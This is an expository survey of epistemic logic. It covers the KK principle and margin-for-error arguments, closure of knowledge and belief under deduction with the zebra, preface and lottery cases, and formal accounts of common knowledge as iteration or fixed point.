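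Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, grants that there is a margin but objects to applying it repeatedly. Suppose that Aya tells her students there will be no quiz on Monday, and Bob tells them there will be none on the day after the last day Aya has ruled out. The students can conclude that there will be no quiz on Tuesday. They can't conclude the same about Wednesday, because Aya did not rule out Tuesday. Cohen argues that the margin principle is similarly limited to what Magoo knows from looking. If he then learns an inch more by reasoning, that knowledge does not come from looking alone, so the principle does not apply to it.

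This blocks the long chain, but it still lets Magoo extend his knowledge of the tree's height by an inch through reflection alone. If the tree had been an inch shorter, it might have looked the same to him, and he might have drawn the same conclusion, which would then have been false. Anyone who accepts safety will want to know why a margin for error applies to what Magoo sees but not to what he infers from it.

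### How the iterations run out

A Kripke model can represent this failure exactly. Its worlds are the possible heights of the tree in whole inches, and each world is linked to itself and to the heights one inch above and below. Let p be "the tree is at least 10 inches tall". Magoo knows p at a given height when p is true there and at both neighbouring heights.

| Height | p | K_a p | K_a K_a p | K_a K_a K_a p |
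|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | false | false | false | false |
| 10 | true | false | false | false |
| 11 | true | true | false | false |
| 12 | true | true | true | false |
| 13 | true | true | true | true |

If the height is 10 inches, Magoo leaves open that it is 9, so he does not know p. If it is 11, he leaves open 10, 11 and 12, so he knows p. But since he leaves open 10, where he would not know p, he does not know that he knows p.

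Each further knowledge operator requires the tree to be an inch taller. Suppose that n iterations of knowledge hold at exactly the heights from 10 + n upwards. Then n + 1 iterations hold at a height h exactly when n iterations hold at h − 1, h and h + 1, which requires h − 1 to be at least 10 + n. So n + 1 iterations hold from 10 + n + 1 upwards. If the tree is 1000 inches tall, more than 80 feet, Magoo has 990 iterations of the knowledge that it is at least 10 inches tall, but not 991.

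The endless iteration holds at a height only if that height is at least 10 + n for every n. No height meets this condition, so the endless iteration holds nowhere. This result depends on the model containing heights below 10 inches. If the shortest possible tree were 10 inches tall, p would be true at every world and every iteration of it would hold everywhere. But if the model includes a height of 9 inches, connected to the rest by one-inch steps, the endless iteration fails at every height.

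KK fails because the links aren't transitive. There are links from 12 to 11 and from 11 to 10, but none from 12 to 10. The failure doesn't come from a flaw in Magoo's reasoning, since he is logically omniscient, like every agent in a Kripke model.

Limits of this kind may also explain the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next term, on a day the pupils don't expect. The pupils argue that it can't be on the last day, because by then they would expect it, nor on the day before, because they have ruled out the last day, and so on back through the term. To rule out each earlier day, they must know that the previous step works, so each day requires another iteration of knowledge. If their iterations run out, they can rule out a day or two at the end of term but not the whole term.

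KK also fails in models less crude than the tree model, where the margin is one inch everywhere and Magoo in effect knows his own margin exactly. Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* gives a more general result, about someone looking at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. She can rule out some positions of the hand, but she can't detect a very small turn. Worlds may differ in other ways too, such as whether she is better at judging some positions than others. Williamson mainly requires that all positions be equivalent in the model as a whole, so that every world has counterparts that differ from it only by a rotation.

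Suppose she can't detect a turn of one degree. By symmetry, she couldn't detect a further degree if the hand had already turned by one, and so on all the way round the dial. If accessibility were transitive, she couldn't rule out any position, but we assumed she can rule out some. So accessibility isn't transitive and KK fails, whatever other details the model contains.

Another argument against KK does not involve perception. It uses a case from Cian Dorr, Jeremy Goodman and John Hawthorne, which *Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow 2017) examines. Someone will flip 1000 fair coins in order, stopping at the first heads. You presumably know that they won't all be flipped. But if a fair coin will be flipped, then for all you know it will land tails. The first coin will be flipped, so you leave open a world where it lands tails and the second is flipped too. In that world you leave open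 one where the third is flipped, and so on. If accessibility is transitive, you therefore leave open a world where all 1000 coins are flipped, and so you don't know that they won't be. Defenders of KK have to deny either that you know the coins won't all be flipped or that the principle about fair coins holds throughout.

### Knowledge as information

Daniel Greco, and Stalnaker in *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015), defend the principle using an account of knowledge in terms of the flow of information. Suppose that, in normal conditions, a tree never looks more than an inch taller or shorter than it is. If conditions are normal and a tree looks 12 inches tall to Magoo, his visual state carries the information that it is between 11 and 13 inches tall, which puts him in a position to know this. They argue that the same state also carries the information that he knows this, because the connection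 between how trees look and how tall they are is part of what makes conditions normal.

To model this, we let a world consist of a height and an apparent height. At a normal world, Magoo leaves open exactly the normal worlds with the same apparent height. When the tree looks 12 inches tall, these are the worlds where it is 11, 12 or 13 inches tall, and at each of them he leaves open the same three. The tree is at least 10 inches tall in all three, so he knows this, knows that he knows it, and so on without end. This holds even if the tree is only 11 inches tall, where the earlier model allowed a single iteration.

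The new model rejects the margin assumption. When an 11-inch tree looks 12 inches tall, Magoo knows that it isn't 10 inches tall, because a 10-inch tree would not look that tall in normal conditions. That seems reasonable, but the tree has the same apparent height in every world he leaves open, so he knows exactly how tall it looks to him. Williamson finds no justification for such perfect access to one's own state. Your body carries exact information about your blood pressure, but you still have to measure it. If Magoo's knowledge of how the tree looks also has a margin for error, the iterations of knowing that he knows run out again.

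The step from "he knows" to "he knows that he knows" can also be challenged, because what is normal can vary from world to world. The step requires that whatever is normally so is normally normally so. But when women had only recently begun to vote, it was normal for women to vote and not yet normal for this to be normal. Sam Carter shows in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (2019) that Greco's defence depends on this requirement, which is a version of axiom 4 for "normally", and finds it implausible. KK then fails without any appeal to safety or margins for error. Not every theory of knowledge as information supports KK either. Mattingly (2023) argues in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis* that it fails on Fred Dretske's version, although closure holds.

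### From "p" to "I know that p"

Das and Salow start from how people find out what they know. Before a holiday, you might wonder whether to take your address book. You go through your friends, recalling where each one lives, and conclude that you know all their addresses. You reach this conclusion by thinking about where your friends live, not about your own mind. Das and Salow describe this as following a rule: if p, believe that you know that p.

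Following the rule means applying it to something you know, so the resulting belief is always true. In this respect it resembles a deductive rule, such as inferring "p or q" from p. If deducing something from what you know always puts you in a position to know it, perhaps following this rule does too.

The trouble is that Magoo's belief that he knows seems unsafe. In Das and Salow's version of the contest, he could easily make the same judgment about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. If the tree is 100 inches tall, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall. By the rule, he comes to believe that he knows this, and he is right. But he might have formed the same belief if the tree had been 98 inches tall, and he would have been wrong, since the most he could have known then is that it was at least 93 inches tall.

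Das and Salow reply that a belief's safety should depend only on errors made on the same basis. In the 98-inch case, Magoo does not know that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, so he is only trying to follow the rule. If his actual belief is based on *following* the rule, his error in the 98-inch case does not make that belief unsafe.

They have a good argument that the basis can't just be trying to follow the rule. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow in it. The sheep nearly escaped, and if it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her falsely that it was there. She would then have drawn the same inference from a false belief. If "trying to follow the rule" were the basis of her actual conclusion, that conclusion would be unsafe, and she would not know a trivial consequence of something she knows.

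However, the basis could also be trying to follow the rule *from a belief based on sight*. This protects closure, because the woman's false belief would have come from what someone told her, but it doesn't protect KK, because both of Magoo's beliefs come from sight. Das and Salow reject this option because they think a belief's basis should explain why the belief is true without irrelevant detail, and it doesn't matter to the woman's conclusion whether she saw the sheep or heard about it. Their defence of KK depends on this point, which is much less compelling than the case of the sheep.

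Williamson also objects to the idea of *sameness* of basis, which is transitive. In the clock case, beliefs formed when the hand is one degree apart should count as having the same basis, and beliefs formed when it is 180 degrees apart should not. But by transitivity, 180 steps of one degree would give the latter beliefs the same basis too. Replacing sameness with similarity, which is not transitive, avoids this problem, but the argument for KK then fails because it relies on transitivity.

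### What a speaker can say

If KK is false, a perfectly coherent person could know that it is raining without being in a position to know that she knows it. It seems she could then properly say, "It's raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." This sounds absurd, and defenders of KK take that as evidence for the principle.

Dorst, in *Abominable KK Failures*, derives a sentence that sounds even worse. Kim, a nervous examinee, can know that Padua is in Italy but can't know that she knows it. Dorst assumes that Kim could be certain of exactly the things she can know, so that she is certain that Padua is in Italy but not that she knows it. Dorst also assumes that anyone who is certain of p and leaves q open is certain that if q, then p. (If you are certain that it will rain and think it might be cold, you are certain that if it's cold, it will rain.) So Kim is certain that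 if she doesn't know that Padua is in Italy, it is in Italy. Since she is certain only of what she can know, she can know this conditional. On the common view that people may assert what they know, she may therefore say, "If I don't know that Padua is in Italy, it's in Italy," which nobody could properly say.

Dorst compares such conditionals with Moore sentences, named after G. E. Moore, such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." Like the remark about the stolen phone, these can be true, but the person they are about cannot know them. Dorst argues that KK, together with closure, makes the odd conditionals unknowable as well. Introspection is already part of the explanation of why an agent can't consistently believe the belief version of Moore's sentence, "p, but I don't believe that p". *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*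 (2026) points out that consistency alone does not stop an agent from believing this sentence. An agent who believes it believes p and believes that she does not believe p. Her beliefs are inconsistent only if she also believes that she believes p, which requires axiom 4.

The appeal to what people can say has a serious weakness, however. *Iteration and Preservation*, an Oxford thesis, points out that if KK explains why "p, but I don't know whether I know p" is odd, then "I don't know whether I know p" should be odd by itself. Suppose you knew that you don't know whether you know p. You would then know that you don't know that you know p. By KK, not knowing that you know p implies not knowing p, so you could infer that you don't know p. But then you would know whether you know p, which contradicts the supposition. So nobody could know the shorter sentence either, yet people properly say such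 things. For example, you might well reply, when asked for an old friend's address, that you don't know whether you still know it.

The thesis explains the longer sentence differently, without appealing to iterated knowledge. It sounds just as odd to say, "The wall is red, but there might be a red light shining on it." People generally don't assert something and immediately raise a possibility that would undermine their knowledge of it.

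## Closure of knowledge and belief under deduction

Williamson's argument about Mr Magoo assumes closure, as every normal logic does. But philosophers use "closure" for several principles of very different strength, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

| Principle | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing all theorems | If φ is a theorem, then K_a φ. | Anyone who has not worked out some complicated tautology |
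| Closure under known implication | If K_a φ and K_a(φ → ψ), then K_a ψ. | A man who knows that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut, but hasn't put the two together |
| Closure under logical consequence | If a knows each of φ1, …, φn, and together they entail ψ, then K_a ψ. | A student who knows the axioms of geometry but not Pythagoras's theorem |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If φ and ψ are equivalent and K_a φ, then K_a ψ. | King William III, in the example below |
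| Splitting conjunctions | If K_a(φ ∧ ψ), then K_a φ and K_a ψ. | Hard to imagine |
| Joining conjunctions | If K_a φ and K_a ψ, then K_a(φ ∧ ψ). | Perhaps an author who stands by each claim in a long book but not by all of them together |

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts Stalnaker's example of King William III, who knew that England could avoid war with France. That claim is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war", because the added part is a tautology. But it would be odd to say that the king knew the longer sentence, because he had no concept of nuclear war. His reasoning was not at fault, since he could not begin to reason about nuclear war without that concept.

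Closure under known implication by itself requires little knowledge. Someone who knows that it is raining and knows no implications satisfies it trivially. Knowing all theorems isn't enough for full closure. A woman who believes whatever she thinks more likely than not believes every theorem, since theorems have probability 1. In the earlier example of the fair die, she also believes that the die will show at most four, and that if it does, it will show three or four. But she doesn't believe that it will show three or four, because that is less likely than not.

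In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, Jago (2006) lists seven closure principles and calls closure under logical entailment the strongest, because it implies all the others. That is right only if the principle covers what several premises jointly entail. The woman with the die believes everything that follows from any single belief, since whatever follows from a sentence is at least as probable as the sentence. But her beliefs are not closed under known implication, which needs two premises.

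### Deriving full closure

Necessitation and the distribution axiom together give closure under logical consequence. Suppose that φ1 and φ2 together entail ψ:

1. φ1 → (φ2 → ψ), a theorem, since the premises entail ψ.
2. K_a(φ1 → (φ2 → ψ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. K_a φ1 → K_a(φ2 → ψ), by distribution and modus ponens from line 2.
4. K_a(φ2 → ψ) → (K_a φ2 → K_a ψ), an instance of distribution.
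5. K_a φ1 → (K_a φ2 → K_a ψ), from lines 3 and 4.

So if a knows both premises, a knows the conclusion. Each further premise takes one more use of distribution, and the same derivation works for belief. Conversely, an agent whose knowledge is closed under consequence knows every theorem, because a theorem follows from no premises, and satisfies distribution, because ψ follows from φ and φ → ψ.

If someone's knowledge is closed under deduction and she knows the axioms of arithmetic, she also knows that 8051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97, because this follows from the axioms. An actual person would have to work it out. She might divide 8051 by 2, 3, 5 and so on until she reached 83, the 23rd prime, or she might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). In a Kripke model she would learn nothing from either calculation, because the factors are 83 and 97 in every world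 where the axioms are true, so the result rules out no world that was open before. Some encryption systems depend on the fact that people who know arithmetic can't find the factors of much larger numbers.

Jago argues that deduction can tell people something new, since mathematicians plainly learned something when they first saw a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This answers the possible objection that deduction is never informative because the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises.

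### What closure might be true of

Even if closure fails for knowledge in the ordinary sense, it may hold for something close to it. The most common candidate is the implicit knowledge described earlier, which is whatever a's *information* settles. Suppose that the factors of 8051 are the combination of a bicycle lock. Someone who knows the axioms has information that settles the combination, yet she can't open the lock. To predict what she will do or say, we need to know which consequences she has drawn, and on this reading K_a doesn't distinguish those from the ones she hasn't. Jago cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's remark that even if the implicit reading is legitimate, we still lack a logic of explicit knowledge.

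Another proposal is that closure concerns *commitment*. A person who asserts the axioms of arithmetic can't consistently deny that 8051 is 83 times 97, so she is committed to it. This is more plausible for belief than for knowledge, because people can commit themselves to falsehoods. But even the belief operator then describes a person's commitments instead of her state of mind. For example, Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent. Since everything follows from a contradiction, he was committed to 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody would say that he believed it.

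Hintikka's own response, in 1962, was a version of the commitment reading. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something he knows. He concluded that his rules define a notion he called *defensibility*, rather than consistency in the ordinary sense. "She knows the axioms but does not know the factors" is indefensible, in his sense, because she could learn the factors from an argument that she would accept, and after seeing it she couldn't reasonably go on saying that she doesn't know them.

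Roderick Chisholm objected in 1963 that this is a strange use of "indefensible", because the statement that she doesn't know the factors may be true, and there is nothing wrong with making it. If anything is indefensible, it is her failure to draw the conclusion. Chisholm suggested that "epistemically scandalous" might be less misleading. Max Hocutt replied in 1972 that this term doesn't fit the statement either, because the scandal is still hers.

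The more damaging objection, which Chisholm also raised, is that the account is circular. Jago presents it as a dilemma. If defensibility depends on which arguments the agent would accept, it does not match Hintikka's logic. Almost anyone accepts at once that nothing is both red all over and green all over, but this is not a theorem. And an intuitionist, who rejects some classical forms of proof, will never accept certain arguments for theorems. If instead any valid proof counts, whether or not the agent would accept it, then the claim that knowing p "defensibly" brings knowledge of q means only that q is provable from p. This is true but gives no reason to connect the rules with knowledge. Hocutt concluded that epistemic logic, on this reading, is "merely logic applied to the propositional contents" of knowledge claims.

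One can also treat closure as an ideal that people fall short of but should approach. However, getting closer isn't always an improvement. Any belief p entails endlessly many claims of the form "p or q", and nobody gains by collecting them. Deduction is also risky for a fallible reasoner, so the ideal is poor advice for such a reasoner, even if it can describe one who never slips. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a slip, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is about 37 per cent. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others have argued that this kind of risk can destroy knowledge even when the reasoner starts from a truth that is certain.

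### The zebra and the painted mule

On all four readings, any failure of closure is due to the limits of people's reasoning. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick denied closure for a different reason, which applies even to perfect reasoners. The principle they reject, as Alspector-Kelly formulates it in *Epistemic Closure*, is that if you know p, and believe q because p implies it, then you know q. This principle already allows for people who don't draw conclusions, since it applies only when you have inferred q from p.

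In an example from Dretske (1970), you see a zebra in its pen at a zoo. It looks like a zebra, and you know that it is one. Zebras aren't mules, so you infer that the animal isn't a mule painted to look exactly like a zebra. According to Dretske, you don't know that it isn't a painted mule. You haven't washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a painted mule would look the same to you.

Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981, gives the same result. It requires a belief to be *sensitive*, meaning that you wouldn't hold it if it were false. Nozick had to add that only beliefs formed by the same method count, because of cases like a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe he was well, but not from seeing him.

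To find out what would happen if p were false, one looks at the nearest world, meaning the one most like the actual world, where p is false. Three worlds are enough for the zoo:

| World | Distance | Animal in the pen | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | actual | zebra | like a zebra |
| r | near | rhino | like a rhino |
| m | far | painted mule | like a zebra |

The nearest world without a zebra in the pen is r. There you would see a rhino and would not believe that it was a zebra, so in the actual world you know that the animal is a zebra. The nearest world with a painted mule in the pen is m. There you would still believe that the animal was not a painted mule, so in the actual world you don't know that it isn't one.

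Nozick wanted closure to fail because its failure answers a sceptical argument. You can't know that you are not a bodiless brain in a vat, fed with exactly the experiences you now have, and the sceptic infers that you don't know you have hands. This inference uses closure, since having hands implies not being a bodiless brain. If closure fails, you can know that you have hands without knowing that you aren't a brain in a vat.

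Wesley Holliday's formal analysis (2015) uses models with worlds ordered in this way. Holliday sets omniscience aside by supposing that the agent believes everything that follows from what she knows, and then works out which closure principles hold on each theory of knowledge. Much depends on whether the agent has to rule out the same worlds for every sentence. In a Kripke model she does, which is why closure holds there. In the zoo example, she must be able to rule out r to know that the animal is a zebra, but m to know that it isn't a painted mule.

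This has consequences unrelated to scepticism. "It is a zebra and not a painted mule" is true only at z, just as "it is a zebra" is. The nearest world where it is false is r, so you know it. But you don't know its second half, so you can know a conjunction without knowing both conjuncts. "It is a zebra or it is not a painted mule" is true at z and r and false at m, so you don't know that either, even though you know the conjunction of the same two sentences.

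Neither Dretske nor Nozick intended all of this. As Alspector-Kelly points out, Nozick gave up the step from "p and q" to p but kept the step from p to "p or q", while Dretske kept both. Both also accepted closure under logical equivalence. Their stated views are therefore inconsistent, since these principles lead from "it is a zebra" to "it is not a painted mule" in two steps. A defender can give up more principles and insist that you can't learn that the animal isn't a painted mule by *any* chain of inference from its being a zebra. That may be so, but an answer to the sceptic has a serious drawback if it implies that someone can know a conjunction without knowing one of its conjuncts.

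Another objection, to which deniers of closure have a better reply, is that the theory seems to allow remarks such as "I know it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a painted mule." Alspector-Kelly describes a couple who read in a posted schedule that their train leaves in half an hour. While his wife is fetching coffee, the husband learns from an agent that the schedule hasn't changed. He could properly say that his wife knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the schedule is unchanged. Perhaps the remark about the mule is odd only because the speaker raises a possibility about his own case that he can't dismiss.

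Those who keep closure have to explain how you know that the animal isn't a painted mule. Some appeal to safety, the condition Williamson uses in Magoo's case. Zoos hardly ever paint mules, so m is far away and your belief could not easily have been false. But the belief would be just as safe if you held it because an astrologer told you, so knowledge must require more than safety.

A more convincing answer is that you knew the animal wasn't a painted mule before you looked. Suppose that, on arriving at the pen, you give a zebra a probability of 97 per cent, a rhino 2 per cent and a painted mule 1 per cent. You then see something that looks like a zebra, which rules out the rhino. The probability of a zebra rises to 97/98, or 98.98 per cent, and that of a painted mule rises to 1.02 per cent. Looking has lowered the probability that the animal isn't a painted mule from 99 to 98.98 per cent,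 so it gave you no evidence against the mule. But if 98.98 per cent is enough to know that it is a zebra, then the 99 per cent you started with, from what you know about zoos, was enough to know that it isn't a painted mule.

This answer depends on distinguishing closure from *transmission*, the claim that you know q *because* you inferred it from p. Dretske's case is a good argument against transmission, since inferring the conclusion from "it's a zebra" adds nothing to your evidence. But you can still know the conclusion from background information, and then closure holds. The answer is weaker when none of your background information bears on the possibility. Being a brain in a vat is an example, because all your background information would seem the same if you were one. Some philosophers reply that we are entitled to reject such possibilities without evidence. Contextualists reply that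 the standards for "knowing" rise when someone mentions such a possibility. On their view, you don't know that you have hands or that you aren't a brain in a vat while the sceptic is talking, but you know both at other times, so closure holds throughout.

### A hundred claims and their conjunction

Denying closure for a single premise is a minority view, but closure for many premises faces problems even if one accepts all the replies to Dretske.

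The preface paradox is about an author who has checked every claim in her book and believes each of them. She also knows that books of this length nearly always contain mistakes, and says so in the preface. If her beliefs were closed under conjunction, she would believe that the book contains no mistakes. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If believing something requires a probability of at least 95 per cent, even an author who reasons flawlessly can believe each claim but not the conjunction of any six.

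Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing. Someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and combines these beliefs, must believe that no ticket will win, which she knows to be false.

Kyburg responded by keeping a probability threshold for belief and giving up closure under conjunction. This is a serious loss, because proofs and scientific arguments routinely combine many premises. "I know p, and I know q, but I don't know p and q" also sounds at least as bad as the remark about the mule. Giving up closure under conjunction also leaves part of the problem in place, because the risk of slips builds up over a long chain of single-premise deductions too.

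Others deny that high probability is enough for belief or knowledge. Most people agree that you don't know, before the draw, that your ticket will lose. One explanation is that your evidence is purely statistical, and nothing distinguishes your ticket from the one that will win. But many ordinary beliefs depend on similar evidence. You remember where you parked half an hour ago, and you seem to know that your car is there. It follows that nobody has stolen it since. Your evidence for this is mostly that few cars are stolen, and some other driver with the same evidence is wrong.

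This response also doesn't help much with the author, whose claims rest on research and not on statistics about books. If joining her claims always preserves knowledge or reasonable belief, she can know or reasonably believe a conjunction that is only 37 per cent likely. Alspector-Kelly names Williamson and Martin Smith as philosophers willing to accept something like this. Requiring probability 1 for belief would avoid the problem, since a conjunction of certainties is itself certain, but it would leave people with hardly any beliefs.

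Hannes Leitgeb developed his stability theory of belief in the 2010s to keep both closure and a link with probability. A proposition is *stable* if it stays more likely than not whenever you learn something compatible with it. According to Leitgeb, a rational agent has a strongest belief, which is stable, and she believes exactly what follows from it. She therefore believes whatever is true at every world in a certain set, the worlds where her strongest belief is true. This is the same structure as in a Kripke model, and it makes her beliefs fully closed under deduction. The probability of her strongest belief is also a threshold, since she believes exactly the propositions that are at least that likely.

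When there are finitely many possibilities, a set of them with probability below 100 per cent is stable if each member is more probable than all the possibilities outside the set combined. In the lottery, each of the 100 outcomes has probability 1 per cent. A set that leaves out even one outcome is not stable, because that outcome is as probable as any member. The agent therefore has no belief about which tickets will lose. But if the only question is whether ticket 17 will win, there are just two possibilities, that it loses (99 per cent) and that it wins (1 per cent), and she can believe that it will lose.

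So what she believes depends on how finely she divides the possibilities, and Leitgeb accepts this. If the author distinguishes every combination of true and false among her 100 claims, the only stable set short of certainty leaves out just the combination in which all of them are false. She can then believe that at least one claim in her book is true, but she can't believe any particular one. If she distinguishes only the number of mistakes, she can believe that at least 98 of her claims are true. This is because zero, one and two mistakes have a total probability of 92 per cent, and the least likely of them, two mistakes, has 18 per cent, more than the 8 per cent for all higher numbers together. Leitgeb answers the preface paradox in a similar way, holding that a careful author believes that the great majority of her claims are true. The theory preserves closure, but an author who seemed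 to believe 100 separate claims believes only something much weaker about them as a group.

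## What common knowledge is: endless iteration, fixed point or public event

The closure principles so far concern one person's beliefs. People who have to act together also need to know about each other's knowledge. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009), in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*, describe two drivers who meet on a narrow English road near the Channel Tunnel, where people just arrived from France tend to forget which side to drive on. Both must swerve to get past. If both know that they should keep left, each may still worry that the other has forgotten. Even if each knows that the other knows, one may worry that the other is unsure about *her* and will suddenly swerve right to avoid her. Each further level of knowledge makes the other driver a little more predictable, but no level removes all doubt.

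A sentence p is *mutual knowledge* in a group G if every member knows it. This is written E_G p, which is short for K_a p ∧ K_b p if a and b are the only members. Mutual knowledge implies nothing about what the members know about each other's knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late, they all know that they all know, and so on.

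Applying the operator twice gives E_G E_G p, or E_G^2 p, which means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. With k operators, E_G^k p is mutual knowledge of level k. *Common knowledge* of p, written C_G p, requires every level:

E_G p ∧ E_G^2 p ∧ E_G^3 p ∧ …

Every sentence of the language is finite, so this endless conjunction is not a sentence, and logicians add C_G as a new operator. Knowing a conjunction means knowing both halves, so with two agents, a and b, level 2 is equivalent to the conjunction of K_a K_a p, K_a K_b p, K_b K_a p and K_b K_b p. Level k is equivalent to a conjunction of 2^k such claims.

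### Why no finite level is enough

Let w0, w1, …, wn be a row of worlds, each with a link to itself. Agent a can't tell w0 from w1, agent b can't tell w1 from w2, a can't tell w2 from w3, and so on alternately. The sentence p is false only at wn. The dinner model was a short row of this kind, with two links, of which b's came first. Here is the row for n = 4:

| World | p | E_G p | E_G^2 p | E_G^3 p | E_G^4 p |
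|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | true | true | true | true | false |
| w1 | true | true | true | false | false |
| w2 | true | true | false | false | false |
| w3 | true | false | false | false | false |
| w4 | false | false | false | false | false |

Everyone knows a sentence at one of these worlds exactly when it is true there and at the neighbouring worlds. So E_G p fails at wn and its neighbour, and each further level also fails one world closer to w0. At w0, mutual knowledge of p therefore holds up to level n − 1 and fails at level n. Since the row can be any length, no finite level of mutual knowledge guarantees the next.

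A level can fail because of a single false claim. Of the sixteen claims that make up level 4 in the table, only K_a K_b K_a K_b p is false at w0. The corresponding claim that starts with b, K_b K_a K_b K_a p, is true because b can tell w0 from every other world.

Mutual knowledge runs out here because each agent is uncertain about the other. Both agents satisfy S5 and have perfect access to their own knowledge. Mr Magoo's iterations also ran out one by one, but because his own accessibility relation was not transitive.

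### Reachable worlds

By the truth clause for knowledge, E_G^k p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world you can get to from w in k steps, where each step follows a link of any member of G. So C_G p is true at w exactly when p is true at every world *reachable* from w in any number of steps. In a finite model, one search through the links is therefore enough to check whether E_G^k p holds at w for every k.

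Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with three players, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each get one of three cards, coloured red, white and blue. Players see only their own cards, so there are six possible deals, and each player can't tell apart the two deals that give her the same card. Suppose that Alice has white and Bob has blue. All six deals are reachable from this one. In each of them, Alice considers it possible that Bob doesn't have blue, so it is common knowledge that she doesn't know he has it. It isn't common knowledge that Alice has white, because in some reachable deals she doesn't.

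For common belief, we follow the belief relations instead and count only the worlds reachable in one or more steps. These may not include the starting world, so a common belief may be false. For example, according to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, economists commonly believed that Aumann was the first to analyse common knowledge formally, and philosophers commonly believed that it was David Lewis. The sociologist Morris Friedell had done so before either of them, in a 1967 report. Some textbooks always include the starting world, which makes no difference for knowledge but would make every common belief true, even though individual beliefs may be false.

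Aumann's version, from 1976, is about agents whose relations partition the worlds into cells. Suppose someone rolls a die, and a and b each learn only which cell of their own partition the result is in:

- a's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6};
- b's cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6}.

The *meet* of the two partitions is the finest partition that keeps together any worlds that a or b can't tell apart. Its cells here are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Worlds 1 to 4 share a cell because a can't tell 1 from 2, b can't tell 2 from 3, and a can't tell 3 from 4. A sentence is common knowledge at a world exactly when it is true throughout that world's cell of the meet, since the cell contains just the worlds reachable from that world. If the roll is 1, it is common knowledge that the roll is at most 4, but it is only mutual knowledge of level 2 that the roll is at most 3. This is because a can't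 rule out 2, at 2 b couldn't rule out 3, and at 3 a couldn't rule out 4.

This way of modelling common knowledge already assumes that some things are common knowledge. The example works only if a and b each know how the other's information divides up the possible rolls, know that they both know this, and so on. Aumann acknowledged that his framework implicitly assumes common knowledge of these partitions.

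Whenever the roll is at most 4, everyone knows that it is. The economist Paul Milgrom called events of this kind *public* in 1981. In a partition model, whatever is common knowledge follows from some public event that has occurred.

### A definition that mentions itself

One can also describe common knowledge without an endless list:

C_G p ↔ E_G(p ∧ C_G p).

p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both p and that p is common knowledge. As a definition, this looks circular. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues defend it by comparing it to a definition in a programming language, where an endless list of zeros can be defined as a zero followed by that same list. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because only one list fits that description, whereas several things may fit the description of common knowledge.

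To see this, read the equivalence as an equation, X = E_G(p ∧ X), in which X is an unknown set of worlds. A solution is called a *fixed point* because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set back. In the die example, let p be "the roll is at most 6", which is true at every world. The equation then has four solutions: the empty set, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} and the set of all six rolls. If we chose {5, 6}, p would be common knowledge only when the roll was 5 or 6. If we chose the empty set, p would never be common knowledge. The empty set is a solution for every p, since nobody can know a contradiction.

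The definition therefore uses the *greatest* solution, which contains all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a greatest solution exists, because enlarging X never shrinks E_G(p ∧ X).

In Kripke models, the greatest solution is the same as the endless iteration. Let I be the set of worlds where every level of mutual knowledge of p holds. The proof has two halves:

1. I is a solution. Everyone knows "p ∧ I" at a world exactly when everyone knows p, everyone knows E_G p, everyone knows E_G^2 p, and so on. These are the claims E_G p, E_G^2 p, E_G^3 p and so on, which are all true at exactly the worlds in I.
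2. I contains every solution. Let X be a solution. At each world in X, everyone knows "p ∧ X", so E_G p is true throughout X. Everyone there also knows X, and therefore knows E_G p, which follows from X. So E_G^2 p is true throughout X too. Repeating the step gives every level, so every world in X is in I.

To show that I contains every solution, we need only assume *monotonicity*, that people who know something know whatever follows from it. Showing that I is a solution also requires assuming that anyone who knows infinitely many things one by one knows them all together. This always holds in a Kripke model, because if each of the sentences is true at every world an agent considers possible, then all of them are true at every such world.

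### Where the two definitions separate

The author in the preface paradox believed each of her 100 claims but not their conjunction. To represent people like her, logicians use *neighbourhood models*, which list the sets of worlds each agent believes at each world instead of using an accessibility relation. In *Belief closure*, Lismont and Mongin (1995) study common belief in such models and assume only monotonicity, which means that an agent who believes a proposition also believes whatever it entails.

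A simple case of their construction has the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a world ω that comes after all of them. At each world, everyone believes a proposition exactly when it is true at one or more earlier worlds. Let p be true everywhere. Nobody believes p at 0, which has no earlier world, but everyone believes it from 1 onwards. Everyone believes that everyone believes it from 2 onwards, and so on. At ω, every finite level of mutual belief holds. But ω is the only world where all the levels hold, and it isn't earlier than itself, so nobody at ω believes that they all hold.

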